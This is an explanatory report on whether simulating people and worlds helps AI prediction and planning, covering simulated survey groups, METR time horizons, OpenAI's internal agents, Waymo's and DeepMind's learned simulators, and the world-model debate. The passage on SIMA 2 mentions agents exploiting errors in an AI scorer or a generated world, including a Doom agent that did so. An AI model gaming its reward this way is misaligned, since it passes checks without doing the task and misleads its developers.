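Simulated groups do tend to vary less in their answers than real groups. In the study by Park and colleagues, the spread of answers from demographic personas was only 70 percent of the real spread, and interviews and surveys raised it to 87 percent. The Twin-2K-500 "digital twins" reached 87.7 percent of the accuracy that human consistency would allow, but *Mind the Gaps* (2026) reports that their answers still varied markedly less than those of real people. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (Özkan, 2026) reports that in a larger study of digital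 twins, the simulated answers varied less than the human ones on 154 of 164 outcomes, and the correlation between the twins and the people they were modeled on was only about 0.2.

Özkan raised the temperature from 0.3 to 1.3, which makes the model's output more random, but the spread stayed at about half the human level. Random variation within each persona doesn't replace the missing differences between personas.

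Simulating a larger group doesn't fix the problem either. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) compares simulated groups of increasing size with samples of real people. As the samples grow, the error of the real ones approaches zero, while the error of the simulated ones levels off above zero. Using more computation to simulate more people therefore removes sampling noise but doesn't correct the model's inaccurate representation of the population.

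### Prompts and remembered results

Small changes in wording can substantially alter simulated answers, a concern that *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) attributes to Schröder and colleagues. When Özkan changed a prompt in a way that ought to affect opinions, the average answer moved by 1.13 points on a ten-point scale. A change that should have made no difference moved it by 1.49 points. A researcher who tried only the relevant change would have concluded that the model had understood it. This is one test of one Qwen model, but it shows why a simulated experiment needs an irrelevant change as a control.

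A model's training data may also contain the outcome it is asked to predict. When Özkan asked a model for the result of a past national election, the predicted vote shares were very close to the official ones, but the result was famous and almost certainly in the training data. He cites a review in which only one of 53 studies controlled for such leaks.

Memorization can't explain all the accurate predictions. In the archive of 70 experiments, the correlations remained high for studies that nobody had published or posted by GPT-4's training cutoff. This is the best evidence that language models can predict how people will respond to something new, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4 needed the simulated respondents to make those predictions.

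### Asking the same model directly

GPT-4 can match human forecasters without simulating people. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, asked it to forecast the effect sizes in a large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effects, against 0.87 for 119 experts. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) also had a model predict conclusions directly, and about 78 percent of its predictions across 276 experiments were right. These studies used different experiments from the simulations above, so the scores don't show which method is better.

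Chen, Hu and Lu (2024), in *Simulating Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 Turbo as an observer and as a participant on the same 15 field experiments. As an observer, the model read each experiment's design and chose between the real conclusion, its reverse and a statement that there was no relationship, and it was right 66 percent of the time. As a participant, it played people in each group of the experiment, and the simulated results matched the real ones 47.9 percent of the time.

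Direct prediction clearly did better, but the test favoured it. The model played each version of a participant only five times, so a difference of three purchases to two between groups could easily be chance. The experiments also came from well-cited papers, and a model that has memorised a paper's conclusion can use it most easily when it is one of the options.

Survey research provides a comparison with less room for sampling noise. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked models how groups such as Democrats or women would answer a question. A model either stated the percentages or wrote out 30 sample answers. The error is the total variation distance,

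TVD = ½ Σ |p<sub>i</sub> − q<sub>i</sub>|,

where p<sub>i</sub> is the real share of answer i and q<sub>i</sub> is the predicted share. If 60 percent of travellers prefer flight B and the model says 80 percent, the distance is 0.2.

| Model | Error when stating percentages | Error when writing 30 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus (2024) | 0.226 | 0.325 |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 |
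| Claude Haiku (2024) | 0.254 | 0.309 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 |

Every model described the group more accurately than it imitated it. Imitation was only slightly more accurate than assuming that all answers were equally common, which would have given an error of 0.363. Part of imitation's extra error may come from the limit of 30 answers, since 30 draws from the true distribution would have an error of 0.115. Meister and colleagues also had the model write all the answers in one sequence, which is cruder than giving each simulated person a separate prompt.

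Özkan used separate prompts for personas drawn from 2,414 Turkish participants in the World Values Survey, and had 40 of them at a time react to a scenario. On average, 69 percent chose the most popular option. When the same model stated the whole distribution at once, it gave the corresponding option 36 percent. Nobody had put these scenarios to real people, so the gap alone doesn't show which figure was closer to the truth. For the election, which has a known result, the stated distribution had an error of 0.051. The simulated voters had an error of 0.454 and gave the largest party 88 percent of the vote, when it actually received 42.6 percent. The model's memory of the result makes the stated distribution look more accurate, but doesn't explain the simulated voters' large error.

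*Automated Social Science* (2024) compared a language model's predictions of simulated experiments with the results of running them. The predictions were on average 13.2 times too large, measured against the simulated results. The same kind of model played every part in the simulations, so the finding shows that the two methods disagree, but not which is closer to human behaviour.

These studies do not show that simulating a group predicts outcomes better than asking the same model directly, and the comparisons with real outcomes tend to favour direct prediction. The two most careful comparisons used models from 2024, and newer models may simulate people better. Simulation could still be worthwhile where people influence each other, as in a rumour about flight A, because a model answering directly would have to work out a long chain of reactions. *SocioVerse2* is built for such cases, but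 claims about real-world causal effects require external validation, as the paper acknowledges.

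## What deployed systems and their developers' claims show

Researchers can remove the simulator from an experimental agent and measure what changes, but nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic or Waymo can do this with their products, so outsiders mostly see how much the systems get done. Agents that act and then read the results have improved greatly since 2023. Commercial developers use learned simulators mainly to train and test other systems.

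### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of this improvement comes from METR, a nonprofit in California that evaluates AI models. A model's 50 percent time horizon, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it, is the length of task at which an agent built on that model should succeed half the time. Length means the time a skilled person needs, and the agent itself is usually several times faster. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. METR gives the model tools and a loop, runs each task six times, and fits a curve that can be written as

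P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>k</sup>),

where t is the human time, h is the horizon, and k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The table shows the growth since GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The values down to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR (2026) and predate a statistical correction that METR made in March. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

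| Model | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | at least 16 hours | above the reliable range |

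When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks don't give reliable measurements above 16 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. If a model solves most of the hardest tasks, METR can't tell from the data at what task length the model's success rate would start to fall.

METR has since added much longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information as reporting that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra have a horizon of about one work week, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. According to *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a METR researcher forecast in early 2026 that the horizon would be 24 hours at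 the end of the year, with a 20 percent chance of more than about 40. A 40-hour week would be at the top of that range.

The update also included tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

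METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimate of any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3.

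Tenfold increases in the time horizon also aren't all equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the tenfold rise from GPT-4 to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, falls within the 2-to-30-minute range, so the rise overstates how much o1 improved on GPT-4.

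In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar. If k were 1, an agent with a 12-hour horizon would succeed 80 percent of the time on three-hour tasks, but 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about seven minutes. An agent buying a non-refundable ticket needs that kind of reliability, but METR doesn't estimate a 99 percent horizon because that would require many more very short tasks.

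### Why the series can't credit one component

GPT-4 already had tools and a loop in these tests, so adding a loop to a model didn't produce long horizons by itself. The series also includes no comparison of an agent with the same model answering in one attempt. Between GPT-4 and Mythos Preview, developers improved the underlying models, trained them to reason for longer and use tools, and built better harnesses. For each new model, METR also chooses a suitable harness, which may be the developer's own, such as Claude Code or Codex. Most earlier models used the same METR harness, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, but METR modified it slightly for o1.

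METR has partly tested the effect of changing the harness. When it moved to new testing software, it ran five models on the original tasks with both setups. o3's horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. These changes are small next to the roughly 90-fold rise from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. But both setups gave the models tools and a loop, so the test doesn't show how the models would do without them. On ARC-AGI-3, changing only the harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13 percent to more than 90 percent.

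Even a complete set of ablations might not give each component a definite share of the gain. Suppose an old model solves 10 percent of tasks without tools and 15 percent with them, while a new model solves 20 percent without tools and 60 percent with them. Tools account for 5 points of the 50-point total gain if the developer adds them before improving the model, but 40 if the developer adds them afterward. Long reasoning and tools probably interact in this way, since a model that detects its mistakes makes better use of an error message.

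*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper on the method, attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Marcus thinks code interpreters, verification and harnesses probably account for much of the recent progress. Both explanations are plausible, but the time-horizon data aren't enough to tell which is right.

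METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research, with access to its internal work, and found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research. This helps explain why the models improved faster, but it doesn't show whether they now predict the results of their actions better.

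The time horizon is a particularly weak test of look-ahead. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work. None of the tasks involves other autonomous agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes have serious consequences in very few. An agent can often do well on them by trying something, reading the error message and trying again, which the traveller's agent can't do with a non-refundable ticket.

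### Agents at work inside OpenAI

*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, summarises data OpenAI has published on how its coding agents perform for its own researchers. The agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. They succeeded 79 percent of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time when writing code for the systems that run finished models.

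These figures imply a 50 percent horizon of roughly three hours or less, under a tenth of a 40-hour work week. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from OpenAI and Google, that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do in real research, and he finds that the gap is growing. METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs, and METR found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. But OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. If they now delegate harder ones, the success rates understate the progress.

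The agents also use far more computation than before. The work they did each day rose from half an eight-hour day per researcher to 5.7 eight-hour days. In October, the median researcher used about $2,400 of computation a day at OpenAI's public prices. More than two thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once, but one person's four agents may be working on unrelated tasks, so this isn't evidence that agents solve a problem better together.

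### Learned simulators in commercial use

Waymo adopted a learned simulator, the Waymo World Model, in February 2026. It is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates an interactive world from a prompt. Waymo uses it to create situations that its driverless taxis rarely or never encounter, such as a tornado, an elephant in the road or snow on the Golden Gate Bridge. Engineers can change the car's actions, rearrange the scene or describe the weather in words. They can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a scene to drive through. The simulator generates lidar data (laser measurements of distance) as well as video.

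This partly answers Lee's earlier objection that simulation depends on scarce real-world data. Genie 3 learned from far more than driving, so it can supply some knowledge of elephants that Waymo's recordings lack. But few recordings exist of real elephants around cars, so it is hard to check how realistically a generated one behaves. And as with Waymo's earlier simulated miles, no controlled comparison shows the effect on safety.

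DeepMind uses generated worlds to train agents. In late 2025 it reported that SIMA 2, an agent built on its Gemini model, could follow instructions in worlds that Genie 3 had just generated and improve by practising in them. Gemini proposed the tasks and estimated how well the agent had done. With this method, people don't have to build every practice world or record every demonstration, but the agent may learn to exploit errors in Gemini's scoring or in the generated world. Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom agent exploited errors of the second kind.

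Mint reports that worlds in Project Genie, the experimental version that Google released to users in January 2026, last at most 60 seconds before they start to lose coherence. Places out of view don't exist until the user enters them. Mint gives the example of a shop where a broken freezer at the back is making the fish rot. A robot trained on generated video wouldn't learn about the freezer, because neither the fault nor the smell appears on camera. In the trip example, the problem with booking flight A appears only when the traveller misses the midnight train, which is much too late for a one-minute world to show.

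In both cases, developers use the simulator before the agent has to act. Waymo can test its driving system on a generated elephant, and the system can later brake for a real one without generating anything. Practice in Genie's worlds changes SIMA 2's policy, and although SIMA 2 may reason about what to do next, it doesn't need to run Genie to choose an action. Both uses are good evidence that developers find learned simulators valuable for training or testing, but they provide little evidence about look-ahead.

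### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, gives look-ahead a central role. He says a world model lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions", according to ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). In his view, language models predict likely words without grounding in physical reality and have no lasting memory of their experience. In The News' *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, he concedes that language models are becoming very good at generating code but concludes that this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all".

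His alternative is the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. An encoder E converts each observation x into a list of numbers, and a predictor F estimates the next list from the current one and the agent's action a. In its simplest form, training reduces the error

‖ F(E(x<sub>t</sub>), a<sub>t</sub>) − E(x<sub>t+1</sub>) ‖<sup>2</sup>.

The model doesn't have to reproduce the picture, so it can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. Long rollouts should therefore take less compute. A person choosing between two trains considers the risk of being late without picturing every second of the journey, and LeCun wants machines to do the same. But training needs a safeguard, because an encoder that gave every observation the same numbers would reduce the error to zero and be useless.

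LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to develop these ideas at his own company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs). LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* reports that the company had no product or research result of its own when it announced its first funding in early 2026. The closest it had was VL-JEPA, a model for images and text that LeCun and some of AMI's future engineers had published in December 2025. With 1.6 billion parameters, VL-JEPA reportedly understands images and video about as well as the best 2-billion-parameter models, while needing 2.85 times fewer decoding operations. This is a gain in the efficiency of describing images and video, not in planning. LeCun's former team at Meta had used a JEPA model to plan a robot arm's movements, but on simple tasks such as picking up and moving objects.

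Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes May 2026 preprints from LeCun's circle that support JEPA's training target but show that current models remain brittle. In September an AMI vice-president said the company was still in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report.

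Language models have improved at tasks that LeCun's argument suggests should be hard for them. By September, GPT-6 Astra could learn the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 without an external simulator. In late November, Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had produced a computer-checkable proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. If that result holds up, it will be difficult to describe such models as merely imitating language.

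But games and formal proofs both give a model clear feedback, and neither involves handling real objects. The weak results on METR's judgement tasks fit LeCun's claim that something is missing, although they don't show that a world model would supply it.

### Li's and Xing's accounts

Researchers also disagree about what a world model should be (Chang, 2026, *What are AI ‘world models’*). Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford and the founder of World Labs, focuses mainly on space. ABC News quotes her as saying that world models learn "the statistical structure of space and time", including how light falls on a surface and how objects respond to force. According to Mint, she wants them to be consistent, interactive and able to take several kinds of input, and she calls language models "wordsmiths in the dark". Her company's product, Marble, creates a complete 3D space at the start,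 so several users can explore it and find the same things in the same places.

LeCun thinks Li's focus on real spaces is too narrow, because many agents will have to work with personnel systems and legal documents. Choosing between two flights, for example, is a task suited to his kind of world model but hardly to Li's. Marble is more consistent than generated video, but ClawBeat describes its uses in games, film effects and robotics as demonstrations more than focused products. The best support for Li's view of language models may come from the counterfactual questions about fluids, where generated video had an uncertain lead over Gemini's chain of thought.

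In *Critiques of World Models*, Eric Xing, president of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, and his colleagues argue that a world model should simulate all the possibilities an agent could act on, whether physical, social or digital. They want it to combine words, which suit things like an airline's refund rules, with continuous representations, which suit things like a moving arm. They also criticise JEPA's training target and prefer a model that must predict the actual observation, because this ties its internal states to real data.

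Xing's group has published more direct tests of planning than AMI or World Labs has, with mixed results. The video model PAN helped a planner in the group's own test, but predicted states made no clear difference in SR²AM.

### The view that prediction emerges inside language models

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that training a large language model already amounts to "learning a world model". To predict text about nearly everything, a model has to learn some of what produced that text. Mint cites a study of a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that the network represented the state of the board, including the colour of individual pieces, and that they could change the model's behaviour by altering that representation.

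Representing the current board isn't the same as running a rollout, though, and Othello has simple, exact rules. The theorem by Richens and colleagues doesn't show that agents run rollouts either. Astra's notes on ARC-AGI-3 are closer to evidence of planning, since the model wrote out sequences of moves before making them. But the notes can't show whether it works the same way on a website or in a kitchen.

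LeCun's and Sutskever's views are easier to reconcile than the public argument suggests. LeCun expects an AI system to use a language model to interact with a separate world model. They disagree about whether that separate model adds much to what a strong language model has learned. Testing this would require comparing the same language model with and without a JEPA simulator, using the same data and computation, on tasks where mistakes have serious consequences.

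Almost everyone in this debate has money at stake. AMI raised $1.03 billion in its first round from investors including Nvidia and Samsung, and World Labs raised $1 billion, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world model company to raise funding. OpenAI and Anthropic sell language models and compete for the longest time horizon. Private philanthropies provide most of METR's funding, but it also receives free computing credits from the AI companies it evaluates, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*.
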